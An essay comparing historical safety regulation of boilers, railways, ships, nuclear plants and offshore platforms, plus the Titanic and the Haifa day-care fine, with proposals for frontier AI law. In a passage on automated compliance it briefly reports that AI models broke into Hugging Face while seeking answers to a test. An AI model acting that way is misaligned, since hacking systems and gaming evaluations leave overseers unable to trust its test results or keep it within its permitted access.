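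By 1900 the association's members were the main backers of a bill to make inspection compulsory, though private inspectors would still have done the work. Hansard's *Second Reading*, which covers that year's debate on a rival bill, shows why voluntary inspection had disappointed people. In 1895 eleven boilers blew up at Redcar and killed twelve men. The insurer's engineers had repeatedly told the owners that the boilers were unsafe but could not force them to act. One MP suspected that the insurer had feared losing a customer. William Houldsworth, who introduced the association's bill, argued that the engineers would have refused to issue a safety certificate if the law had required one.

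Alfred Hickman, an opponent, repeated the old argument that compulsory inspection would take responsibility away from the owner, who was the best judge of his own boiler.

The casualty figures are inconclusive. Deaths from explosions fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 51 a year from 1878 to 1881 and 29 a year from 1883 to 1885. But the decline began before the 1882 Act, and Bartrip lists several other possible causes, including stronger steel, better medical care, private inspection and an 1880 law that made employers easier to sue.

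Even the longer trend is uncertain. According to Hansard, James Bryce, the president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same as in 1871. In 1900 Alfred Emmott, an MP and a director of a boiler insurance company, said that explosions had fallen from 56 a year in 1866–75 to 28 a year in 1888–97, although the number of boilers had grown enormously. The two men were probably counting different things. Emmott counted only boilers that generated steam, whereas the 1882 Act also covered steam pipes, valves and other vessels.

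Emmott also compared inspected boilers with uninspected ones, assuming that half of the country's 150,000 boilers were inspected and insured. About seven of those exploded each year, against at least 21 of the others. Careful owners were more likely to pay for inspection, as a witness had told the 1870 committee, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. Still, the owners with the better record had both an inspector's approval and insurance against loss. If approval had made owners much more careless, their boilers should not have done so well.

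### Railways

On the railways the Board of Trade had more power, but it relied mainly on advice. It could stop a new line from opening until the company had met its requirements. On existing lines it could investigate accidents and recommend improvements, and by the 1870s it was recommending three in particular. Block working divides a line into sections and allows only one train in each section at a time. Interlocking connects signals and points mechanically, so a signalman cannot signal a train onto a conflicting route. Continuous brakes act on every carriage, and an automatic version also engages if the train breaks apart.

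In April 1877 Viscount Bury asked the House of Lords to declare that when Parliament interfered in how railway companies ran their lines, it made accidents more likely "by dividing responsibility". According to Hansard, he cited Captain Tyler, a Board of Trade inspector, who had warned that a proposed tribunal would relieve companies of responsibility and discourage invention. Tyler had also criticized the companies. A few years earlier he had reported that well-known precautions could prevent most accidents and that the richest companies were among the most neglectful.

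Bury was attacking the recommendations of a Royal Commission on railway accidents. Two of its members replied that they had taken care not to name any device. On brakes, they had asked only that every train be able to stop within 500 yards, a goal-setting rule that companies could meet however they liked. Lord Cottesloe proposed that Parliament compel companies to adopt proven improvements but leave them responsible for safety. The prime minister, Disraeli, wanted to keep things as they were, and said that companies listened to the Board's suggestions as attentively as if those suggestions had the force of law. Hansard records that the peers withdrew all their motions.

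The companies' record on brakes does not support Disraeli's argument. The Board had been asking for better ones since 1858. In 1877 it set out conditions, reproduced in Hansard, that brakes should act instantly, apply themselves in an accident and be in daily use. Two years later the MP William Baxter told the Commons that the London and North Western Railway had since fitted 600 brakes, none of which met the conditions. Baxter had also heard that companies had stopped fitting brakes while they waited to see what Parliament would require, although he was not sure this was true. In the same debate, Hansard reports, Colonel Makins, who was connected with another railway, complained that the Board would not say which of several rival brakes it preferred. He said that if it did, it would be "accepting a serious amount of responsibility", but the companies would at least know what to do.

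Relying on advice also left the blame divided. Hansard's *Railway Accidents Resolution*, from 1873, reports that a railway chairman told his shareholders the Board of Trade was as responsible for accidents as the companies were. Parliament also tried publicity. According to Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading*, laws of 1871, 1873 and 1878 required companies to report their accidents and their progress with block working, interlocking and brakes.

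On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew divided it, and the rear carriages rolled back down the hill into the train behind. The collision killed 78 people and injured 260. The official report, quoted in Hansard, concluded that an automatic brake would in all probability have prevented it. With block working, the second train would still have been standing at Armagh station. According to Hansard, the company used block working on only 23 of its 518 miles, and none of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's conditions. This was an extreme case, but other companies had fallen short too. Hansard shows that twelve years after the Board issued its conditions, about 40 percent of the rolling stock on English lines had no continuous brake or had one that failed them.

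Within weeks of the accident the government introduced a broad railway safety bill, but Michael Hicks Beach, the president of the Board of Trade, said it met "very large and persistent opposition" (Hansard). He replaced it with a narrower bill, which Parliament passed before the end of August. The Act let the Board order companies to adopt block working, interlock their points and signals, and fit automatic continuous brakes to passenger trains. It specified what the brakes had to do but left companies free to choose which make to buy. Compliance took time, and by the end of 1890 the company involved at Armagh had block working on only 14 percent of its double track and less than 9 percent of its single track, according to figures an MP cited in Hansard.

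Deaths before and after the Act are a poor measure of its effect. Train accidents killed 155 passengers from 1872 to 1875, about one for every 12 million journeys. The Armagh collision alone killed half that number, so a single accident could hide any trend. Many companies had also begun to fit the equipment before the Act required it.

In the 1873 debate, Henry Selwin-Ibbetson offered a more useful comparison, between companies. He listed six that had not generally adopted block working and interlocking. In 1872 they had 95 collisions on 6,208 miles of line, or 15 per thousand miles. Five companies that used block working widely had 10 collisions on 1,603 miles, or 6 per thousand. He had chosen the six because of their bad records, which exaggerates the difference, and he did not adjust for the amount of traffic. The figures are evidence that the safety equipment reduced collisions, but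 they cannot show whether compulsion makes a company less careful, because most of the five had adopted block working by choice.

### Ships

An overloaded ship sits low in the water and can sink in heavy seas. In the 1870s, Samuel Plimsoll, an MP and coal merchant, campaigned for a mark on the hull to show how deeply a ship could safely be loaded. Sailors had little power to protect themselves. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety* describes a prison inspector's report from the 1850s that found nine of the twelve prisoners in the jails of south-west England were sailors who had refused to sail in ships they thought unseaworthy.

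Cowen recalled in the boiler debate that opponents of ship inspection had predicted owners would become careless and leave safety to the officials. In the same debate, Cameron complained that the Board of Trade's instructions on where to place watertight bulkheads might have sunk ships, and that its lifeboat rule depended on a ship's tonnage, regardless of whether it carried coal or emigrants. A tonnage rule still governed lifeboats when the Titanic sailed in 1912. Cameron's objections to these badly designed rules are good ones, but a bad rule can kill people even if the owner feels fully responsible.

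A Royal Commission declined to recommend a load line, according to Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line*. Parliament made one compulsory anyway in 1876, but let each owner decide where to put it. According to Hansard, the president of the Board of Trade told the Commons the next year that the Act deliberately allowed owners to move the line for every voyage. This made some sense, because a safe depth in summer may be dangerous in winter. But it also let reckless owners put the line wherever they liked, and some apparently painted it on the funnel, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll Line*. Because the law left responsibility entirely with the owner, sailors could not tell from the line whether a ship was safe.

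The 1876 Act did contain a more serious duty, making it a crime to send a ship to sea in a state that endangered the people on board. The RNLI, a lifeboat charity, thought the value of this section could hardly be overestimated. But prosecutors needed the consent of the Board of Trade or a colonial governor.

Meanwhile Lloyd's Register, a private body that surveyed ships, collected data on their strength and construction. The Board used the data to draw up load-line tables in 1886, and in 1890 Parliament stopped owners from choosing where to put the line. Sending an unseaworthy ship to sea remained a crime, so an owner who loaded exactly to the official line could still be prosecuted if the hull was rotten.

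The effect on deaths at sea is hard to measure, as Lloyd's List acknowledges. Steam was replacing sail, Parliament had passed a separate law on grain cargoes in 1880, and a bad winter could sink many properly loaded ships. The law also changed in two stages, so a comparison that starts in 1876 mixes fourteen years in which owners chose their own load lines with the later years of official ones.

### Who takes the blame, and who takes care

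In the nineteenth century, approval by an inspector could shift blame away from a boiler's owner, even if it did not come from the government. Fairbairn told the 1870 committee that if an owner had submitted to inspection and the inspector had carried it out, neither was to blame for an explosion. Cameron, who favoured private inspection, admitted that courts sometimes gave it too much weight. Owners could also use the lack of inspection as an excuse. In 1895 a boiler that had corroded until parts of it were "as thin as an old sixpence" killed five men in Halifax. The owner's lawyer told the inquiry it was lamentable that Parliament had not made inspection compulsory. A jury acquitted the owner of manslaughter.

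For much of the century, however, owners had little legal responsibility for inspection to take away. An injured worker usually could not win damages if a fellow worker had caused the accident, and few workers could afford to sue. An engineer who gave evidence in 1871 knew of no case in which a bereaved family had sued a boiler owner under the law on fatal accidents. Alexander Macdonald, who supported inspection, told the Commons that an owner stood to lose his boiler and the brickwork around it, while the widows and orphans went to the workhouse. The argument that inspection takes responsibility away from owners had more force by 1900, when they faced official inquiries, fines and claims for compensation.

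It is harder to say whether owners actually became less careful, because nobody measured it. The closest evidence from the time is Emmott's. Inspected boilers had seven explosions a year, and he attributed about two to defects that inspection could have caught and five to mistakes by the people tending the boilers. If owners had become less careful because an inspector had approved the boiler, such mistakes would probably have become more common. But Emmott did not give the rate of these mistakes for uninspected boilers, so we can't tell whether five was high. Modern studies of injuries at inspected workplaces come closer to an answer.

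A law can add inspection and leave the duty with the owner, as the load-line law did. Emmott suggested something similar for boilers. After an explosion, the owner would have to prove that the boiler was suitable and well maintained, that a competent person had inspected it regularly, and that a competent person was in charge of it. A certificate would not excuse an owner who had left an untrained boy in charge. In the 1877 railway debate, the Duke of St Albans proposed punishing companies for endangering passengers even if nobody had died. That would have given a company a reason to stay careful after an official had approved its equipment.

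Approving an AI model before release would be much like certifying a boiler. The evaluator would test the model at one point, but the developer would still decide who could use it, watch for misuse, protect it from theft and modify it later. A law can make clear that approval does not excuse carelessness in these tasks, and Anthropic's 2026 proposal partly does this by denying developers automatic immunity under state law. The Victorian argument would be strongest against a law that gave developers immunity for passing an easy test. It is weaker for catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them, because the threat of a lawsuit then gives the developer too little reason to be careful, as it did with boiler owners in the 1860s.

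## Does following rules replace thinking about safety?

Even a company that is fully liable for its machines can run them badly if the law keeps its engineers busy with the wrong things. Critics of detailed regulation argue that safety experts are scarce, and that proving compliance takes time they could spend looking for hazards. They also argue that a rule that specifies a method can keep it in use after someone has found a better one, and that staff may come to believe that a plant that follows the rules must be safe.

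The point about outdated methods applies mainly to prescriptive rules, although a regulator's guidance on how to meet a goal can become a rule in practice. But proving that a company has met a goal also takes experts' time, and staff can assume a machine is safe because a document about it was approved.

Time lost to following rules lowers safety only if the company cannot replace it. Suppose complying with a law takes a tenth of a 50-person safety team's time, which equals the work of five people. If trivial items take up 95 percent of that effort, as Amodei wrote they can, the team loses the work of almost five people. If the company hires five more, it spends more money but does as much safety work as before. If it cannot find them, it does less safety work, unless the law also makes it do something valuable that it would have skipped.

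Three official inquiries, two British and one American, accepted part of this argument after examining how detailed rules had worked.

### The Robens report

In May 1970 the British government asked a committee under Alfred Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the law on safety at work. Each year about 1,000 people were dying at work and half a million were injured. In its 1972 report, which the Australian lawyer John Payne (2018) enclosed with *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, the committee's first complaint was that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations applied to different workplaces. Some witnesses thought that this much law might have become counter-productive, and the committee agreed. It said people had learned to see safety as a matter of rules imposed from outside, when the main responsibility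 lay with those who created the risks and those who worked with them.

The rules also went out of date. One set, from 1921, governed a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. The rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry. New regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to issue, and one set took fifteen, according to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*.

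Complicated law could take up inspectors' attention too. A factory inspector visited old oil tanks due for demolition at Dudgeons Wharf in London. He was unsure which of two sets of legal provisions applied and referred the question to his superior. The question was still unanswered two weeks later, when there was an explosion at the site. The committee did not claim that the confusion caused the explosion, but it thought the inspector should have been free to ask which experts could best advise on the tanks.

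The committee's figures came from a 1966 survey of 140 building sites, which had 270 reportable accidents over six months. Only 50 of these involved a clear breach of regulations. The inspectors thought that more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

This is good evidence that the rules did not address most accidents, but not that the rules made anyone less careful. When a rule about guarding machinery works, the accidents it prevents are never counted, and those that remain are mostly ones no rule covers. The Chief Inspector of Factories had made much the same point in his report for 1969. Deaths in factories had fallen from 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. The committee believed detailed regulation had served the country well in the past, though it admitted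 this was hard to demonstrate.

The Robens committee wanted "a more effectively self-regulating system", but it also recommended a single national authority, a unified inspectorate and higher fines. Its report was therefore not the case for leaving industry alone that people often remember. Inspectors would be able to act before harm occurred by ordering an employer to correct a danger or stop work without first going to court. Manufacturers would have to test new substances for safety before selling them for industrial use. The law would also cover most of the roughly five million workers whom no safety statute protected. The committee reserved prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, and Payne cited the committee in 2018 to support criminal penalties for employers who deliberately underpay their staff.

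The committee's case for self-regulation was strongest for everyday accidents, such as falls and badly handled loads, which an inspector who visits once a year can do little to prevent. For major hazards, such as large stores of explosive or flammable material, it proposed special controls and an expert unit. The catastrophes that worry AI legislators are more like these major hazards than everyday accidents, so the report supports self-regulation of frontier AI less than its general message suggests.

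Parliament adopted much of the plan in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which is still Britain's main workplace safety law. The results remain in dispute. Brodie (2025), in *Work and Health*, praised a book that found "stark deficiencies" in the present system. This suggests that replacing detailed rules with general duties was not enough, though it does not show that the old rules were better.

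### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny. It reported in October that regulations as long and complex as those then in force could themselves harm nuclear safety. Power companies, their suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put immense effort into compliance, and they had come to equate it with safety.

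For example, the training of the plant's operators met the NRC's standards, but the Kemeny commission called those standards "shallow" and inadequate for responding to the accident, as Time's *Energy* reported in 1979. The company had complied and was still unprepared. But this rule required too little, and a more demanding rule about training would have helped.

The commission's criticism of accident planning fits the argument better. Regulators and engineers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and given less attention to small leaks, which were more likely and could also uncover the core. Amodei makes a similar complaint that some of the biggest risks are not on the list.

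The plant's owner probably would not have done better with fewer rules and only its own interests to guide it. The NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, the most the law allowed, but the owner also lost a reactor, and the cleanup eventually cost about $1 billion. The owner had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident but didn't understand how it could happen.

Kemeny's commission thought the NRC in its existing form could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It proposed replacing the agency's five commissioners with a single administrator, improving inspection and raising penalties. It also told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies met them.

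### The nuclear industry inspects itself

The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it has shown them at meetings of the industry's chief executives, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premium. The visitors have run reactors themselves, so they can judge things that are hard to put into a regulation, such as whether managers listen to bad news.

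INPO has no power to close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, its inspectors criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the recovery plan was inadequate, and senior executives left. The company took INPO's criticism seriously only after the regulator had acted.

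The NRC relied on INPO in turn. In 1985 it decided to depend on INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing its own rule. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that Congress had required binding requirements, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993 but kept using the accreditation. INPO supplied detailed knowledge, and the NRC gave plants a strong reason not to ignore it.

Two conditions helped INPO. A serious accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had reason to worry about the worst-run plants. Most power companies were also local monopolies, so they could share what they knew without helping a competitor. AI developers might all suffer from a disaster at one of them, but they compete for the same customers. Amodei's request that governments waive antitrust law for cooperation on safety is partly an attempt to address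 this problem.

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in autumn 2026 has no government oversight behind it. Peach Bottom suggests that such an accord would be least effective at the company that needed it most.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 people.

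Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion and reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the oil platform only weeks before the explosion and found little wrong. Cullen judged the inspections too superficial to be a useful test of safety. The rules mostly covered particular pieces of equipment, but the fatal mistake was in how one shift told the next what it had done.

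His main remedy was the safety case, a written argument by the operator that its installation is safe. The operator identifies how a major accident could happen, estimates how likely each possibility is and how many people it could harm, and shows that its equipment and management keep the risk acceptably low. The regulator examines the case and can reject it, and an operator may not run the installation without an accepted case. The operator must revise the case if it makes a major change.

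This shifts the work of finding hazards to the people who know the installation best. It also gives the regulator more power than it had under a list of equipment rules, because meeting every rule no longer entitles the operator to keep operating. Cullen recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive, which had grown out of the Robens report. He wanted most new regulations to set goals, but he expected to keep some detailed ones.

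A safety case can still become a substitute for thought. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated the work as a paper exercise. They missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. They had no prescriptive list of what to check, so people can still mistake paperwork for safety when goals replace rules.

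The safety case therefore addresses the complaint about outdated methods much better than the complaint about scarce experts, because a good safety case takes a great deal of skilled work and even a bad one can take almost as much.

### Principles and rules for AI

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) considered how to make the same choice for frontier AI. Their "rules" and "principles" correspond closely to prescriptive and goal-setting rules. A rule might require a developer to follow a particular test protocol, while a principle might require only that the developer's models be safe and secure.

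With a specific rule, the company knows what to do and the inspector knows what to check, but the rule can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts more easily to new knowledge, but it is less certain and more expensive to enforce because someone has to judge each case. Most laws fall between the two, and the right balance can differ between requirements. American nuclear regulation, for example, has moved towards principles over time.

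For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding more rules later. In the meantime, regulators and independent bodies would closely watch how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently hire people able to do this. Two of the proposal's seven stated assumptions are that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, which is a reason to leave the methods to them, and that their incentives do not match the public interest, which is a reason to watch what they do. In its 2024 letters, Anthropic was also wary of early rules, but it wanted less supervision of the plans that companies wrote.

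The most questionable assumption is that regulators with limited expertise are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. An official needs little expertise to check whether a developer ran a required test, but a lot to judge whether it chose the right tests. If regulators never gain that expertise, they may accept whatever the company sends. California's SB 53 follows only part of the advice, because it leaves outside audits optional.

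Schuett and colleagues list safety cases among the measures for enforcing safety before harm occurs. A safety case would be harder for an AI developer to write than for an oil company. Engineers can calculate how gas spreads through an oil platform, but nobody can yet reliably predict a frontier model's behavior from its inner workings. An honest safety case would often have to admit this. That admission would be valuable if the regulator could then require more testing or block the model's release, but much less so if the developer only had to file the document.

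### When a rule measures the wrong thing

Even a law that doesn't prescribe methods has to define what it covers, usually with a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the legislature cares about. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock describe how proxies fail as technology changes.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers to stop other countries from using them to design weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the threshold to 85 billion. By then buyers could also link many cheap, unrestricted machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

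Other laws failed much faster. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition of such cars also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home music recording that was written with digital tape in mind and left out computer hard drives. Within six years a court found that the law did not apply to an early MP3 player.

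These laws wasted effort or let their targets avoid them, but a useless rule does not necessarily lower safety. It does so if it takes experts away from better work or encourages companies to choose a more dangerous design that the rule does not cover. A failing proxy is also less likely to do lasting damage if someone can correct it quickly. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under American export limits, the Commerce Department announced a new rule in October 2023 and put it into force less than a week later. Robens had found an average delay of five years. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends regular reviews, quick updates and a statement of purpose in the law itself.

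The most common proxy in AI law is the amount of computation used to train a model. It began as a reasonable guide to a model's abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that it is getting worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation after a user asks a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

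A law could instead apply to models with a known dangerous ability, but a developer could then avoid the law by not testing for that ability. This is one of the clearest ways a badly written rule could lower safety, because the company best placed to discover the danger would benefit from not looking for it. The legislature can remove that incentive by requiring developers to test for the ability whether or not their models are known to have it.

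Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. Such a law could address the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee, which are not properties of a model. It could also require regular reports, so lawyers would not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Its requirements could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

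The break-in at Hugging Face shows the advantage of regulating companies rather than individual models. One of the models involved was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty that began at release would not have covered it, but a duty on OpenAI to control the risks of all its testing could have. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that this approach has a weakness, since a smaller company might one day build a model that can help with a biological weapon while spending far less than the threshold. SB 53 already combines a threshold for models with one for companies.

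### What compliance costs, and whether AI could do the work

The argument about scarce experts depends on how much of their time compliance takes. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper by two writers who lean in opposite directions on AI regulation, collects figures on compliance costs from other parts of the economy. By one estimate, regulatory tasks account for 1.34 percent of an average firm's labour costs. By another, quality rules in nuclear plants add 23 percent to the cost of concrete and 41 percent to the cost of steel.

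These figures give little idea of the burden on an AI safety team, which may do a large part of its company's compliance work. Amodei's 95 percent doesn't show the size of that burden either, because it describes only how the effort was divided. A useful record would show how many hours safety staff spent on each duty, what they put aside, and whether they would have done the same work without the law. Whether they would have done it anyway is especially important for SB 53, since much of it codifies what large developers already claimed to do. Time spent testing a model for dangerous abilities is not lost to compliance if staff would have run the tests anyway, even if they must now report the results.

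AI may also lower the cost of compliance. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* says that models could run safety tests, look for security flaws, monitor incidents and draft reports to regulators. They could not guard a data centre in person or shorten a waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested in November 2026. The paper proposes that a legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only once automation brings the cost of compliance below a set level. Small companies would then have less to fear from the law, and nobody would have to predict years ahead when compliance would become affordable.

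However, an AI system that can test and secure a frontier model with little help is itself very capable, so the dangers the law was meant to address might arrive before the law takes effect. A legislature could reduce this risk by imposing the most urgent duties immediately and delaying only the expensive paperwork.

Automation also does nothing to stop people from equating compliance with safety, and it could make them more likely to do so. Much of the value of a safety case comes from making the people who run an installation work out how it could fail. If a model writes the case and a manager signs it, the company saves its experts' time, but the experts may learn nothing. A developer that lets models run its safety tests will also need experts to check that the models have not cheated, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test.

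## Does a legal minimum pull the best companies down?

Even a company with enough experts for both paperwork and testing might test less once a law sets a minimum. Critics who expect such a company to do only what the law requires have three mechanisms in mind but seldom distinguish between them.

Companies may come to treat the legal minimum as the target. A safety team that wants another month of testing then has to explain why the required amount isn't enough, and its managers can answer that the regulator thinks it is. A rule may also weaken people's sense that they ought to be careful, if they come to see carelessness as something the company can pay for. And when a rule requires one company to do safety work, another may rely on that work instead of doing its own.

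These mechanisms would have different observable effects. If companies treat the minimum as a target, they will cluster at or just above it, and a higher minimum will move them all up. If a rule has destroyed a company's motive for safety work, its standards will stay low even after the legislature repeals the rule. If one company has left the work to another, the first company's standards will fall while the second's rise, and anyone who looks at only one of them will misjudge the law's effect.

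### The Titanic's lifeboats

When the Titanic left Ireland in April 1912, she complied with British law on passenger ship safety, according to the *Findings of the Court* from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into her loss. She had 2,201 people on board and lifeboat places for 1,178 of them, or 54 percent. The law required only 962 places, so her owners had exceeded the minimum by 22 percent.

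The minimum was badly out of date. *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, traces it to a table that the Board issued in 1894. The table required more lifeboats for larger ships, but only up to 10,000 tons, since the largest emigrant ship then afloat was just under 13,000. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons, but the law required no more lifeboats for her than for a ship of 10,000 tons.

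Some evidence suggests that the table had become a target. Alexander Carlisle, who had helped to design the ship, testified in the Limitation of Liability Hearings' *Deposition of Right Honorable Alexander Montgomery Carlisle* that "All we had to do was to make her pass the Board of Trade." He also said that the ship's davits, the cranes that lower lifeboats, could have handled 64 boats, while she carried 20. But Carlisle was describing the builder's job, and he agreed that the owners could have fitted more boats if they had wanted them.

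The owners didn't treat the minimum as a target in any strict sense. They had gone above it, and they never asked the Board to approve the ship's watertight compartments, although approval would have lowered the requirement to 756 places.

An older and much lower minimum had not stopped careful owners from exceeding it either. In 1886 the law never required an emigrant ship to have boats for more than 216 people, however many were aboard. A committee of Board officials found that many owners provided far more than that, while others did only what the law required. For a ship like the Titanic, the 1894 table more than quadrupled the old requirement. The inquiry did not compare what careful owners provided before and after the change, so the case can't show that a minimum lowered anyone's standards.

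It does show how a minimum can stay too low. Alfred Chalmers, who advised the Board on nautical matters from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry he had not changed the table because Atlantic travel had an excellent safety record, ships were getting stronger, and more boats would crowd the decks and need more crew. His last reason, "and not the least", was that owners were voluntarily exceeding the table, and he thought a government department should hold back while they did. The Commissioner found much of the explanation persuasive but did not think it justified the delay, partly because owners who carried extra boats had evidently found the official number insufficient.

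So the careful owners' conduct helped keep the minimum low for everyone, including owners who would never do more than they had to. The same could happen with frontier AI if legislators see the leading developers exceed SB 53 and conclude that nobody needs a stricter law.

The Board began to revise the table in 1911. Its chief ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have given the Titanic enough lifeboat places for everyone aboard when she sank, although it offered reductions for ships with good watertight compartments. The Board then consulted an advisory committee. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry noted that the committee's proposal would have required only 830 places on a ship equipped like the Titanic, and this was fewer than the existing law required. The Board was still discussing lifeboat dimensions when the ship sank, and it replied to the committee on 16 April 1912, the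 day after.

More boats alone would not have saved everyone. The boats had places for 1,178 people, but only 712 survived. At least eight boats left with empty seats, partly because many passengers did not realise they were in danger and partly because the officers were unsure how much weight the boats could bear. The crew had held no boat drill. An owner could meet a target for boat capacity and still be unprepared to use the boats.

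### The fine for late parents

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract did not mention any penalty.

For the first four weeks, the two economists only counted late collections. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (just under three dollars) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres dropped the fine. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

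| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Twelve weeks with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Four weeks after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after they dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not choose between them.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often. For all they knew, a manager might expel their child. The fine led them to think the worst they faced was 10 shekels. They tested this over a few weeks, saw no other reaction and came late more often. When the centres dropped the fine, the parents still had no reason to fear anything worse.

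The other explanation is about social norms. Parents may at first have seen the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, which they shouldn't abuse. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much as they liked without feeling guilty. This explains why lateness rose, but explaining why it stayed high also requires assuming that people keep treating something as a commodity after its price has fallen to zero.

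In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres and got the same result. This time they recorded each family separately, and found that the fine mainly made the least careful parents worse. Families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness more than those who had usually been punctual.

In later online surveys that described the day-care situation, however, a fine made respondents less willing to be late, and they went back to their earlier answers once it was removed. People do not always do what they say they would, so these results do not overturn the field experiments, but they are a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law of fines. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

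The study applies only partly to companies. The fine applied to parents who were late, and their counterparts in AI would be developers below the legal minimum. A developer far above the minimum pays no fine and has no new price to consider. If a law weakens that developer's motives, it must do so less directly, in a way the Haifa data do not test. For example, staff might conclude that safety is now the legal department's job.

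The information explanation fits companies better, since it doesn't depend on guilt. Before a law passes, a developer may fear an unknown reaction to a serious failure, from a lawsuit to an outright ban. A small, fixed fine could replace that fear with a known cost. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies that carry its main duties. The parents' 10-shekel fine was 0.7 percent of the monthly day-care fee. But the parents seem to have concluded that nothing worse than the fine could happen. A developer has no grounds for that conclusion, because people harmed by its model can still sue and the legislature can still pass a stricter law.

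Giving an authority the power to stop a release also avoids the problem, because a developer can budget for a fine but cannot pay to get around an order to keep a model off the market. The Haifa experiment is therefore most relevant to laws whose only sanction is a modest fine, and even there it mainly suggests setting a larger fine.

### When a rule on one company lets another do less

A company might also do less on safety, even if its motives stay the same, because a law requires someone else to make up the difference. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this.

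The model has two companies. G makes a general-purpose AI model, and D adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. G moves first and brings the technology to a safety level *g*. D then raises it to a final level *s*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* times *s*. G receives a share *δ* of the revenue and D receives the rest. Each company pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so every further step is more expensive than the last. Their profits are:

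G's profit = *δrs* − *c*₀*g*²

D's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *g*)²

The numbers *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. In the simplest case, *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. G's profit is then *s*/2 − *g*², and D's is *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)².

Without any law, D keeps adding safety until the next small step costs as much as it earns. Each extra unit earns D 0.5 in revenue and costs 2(*s* − *g*) at the margin. These are equal when *s* − *g* is 0.25, so D adds that much regardless of what G has done. G knows this, and each unit of its own safety work also earns it 0.5 and costs 2*g* at the margin, so G stops at 0.25 too. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

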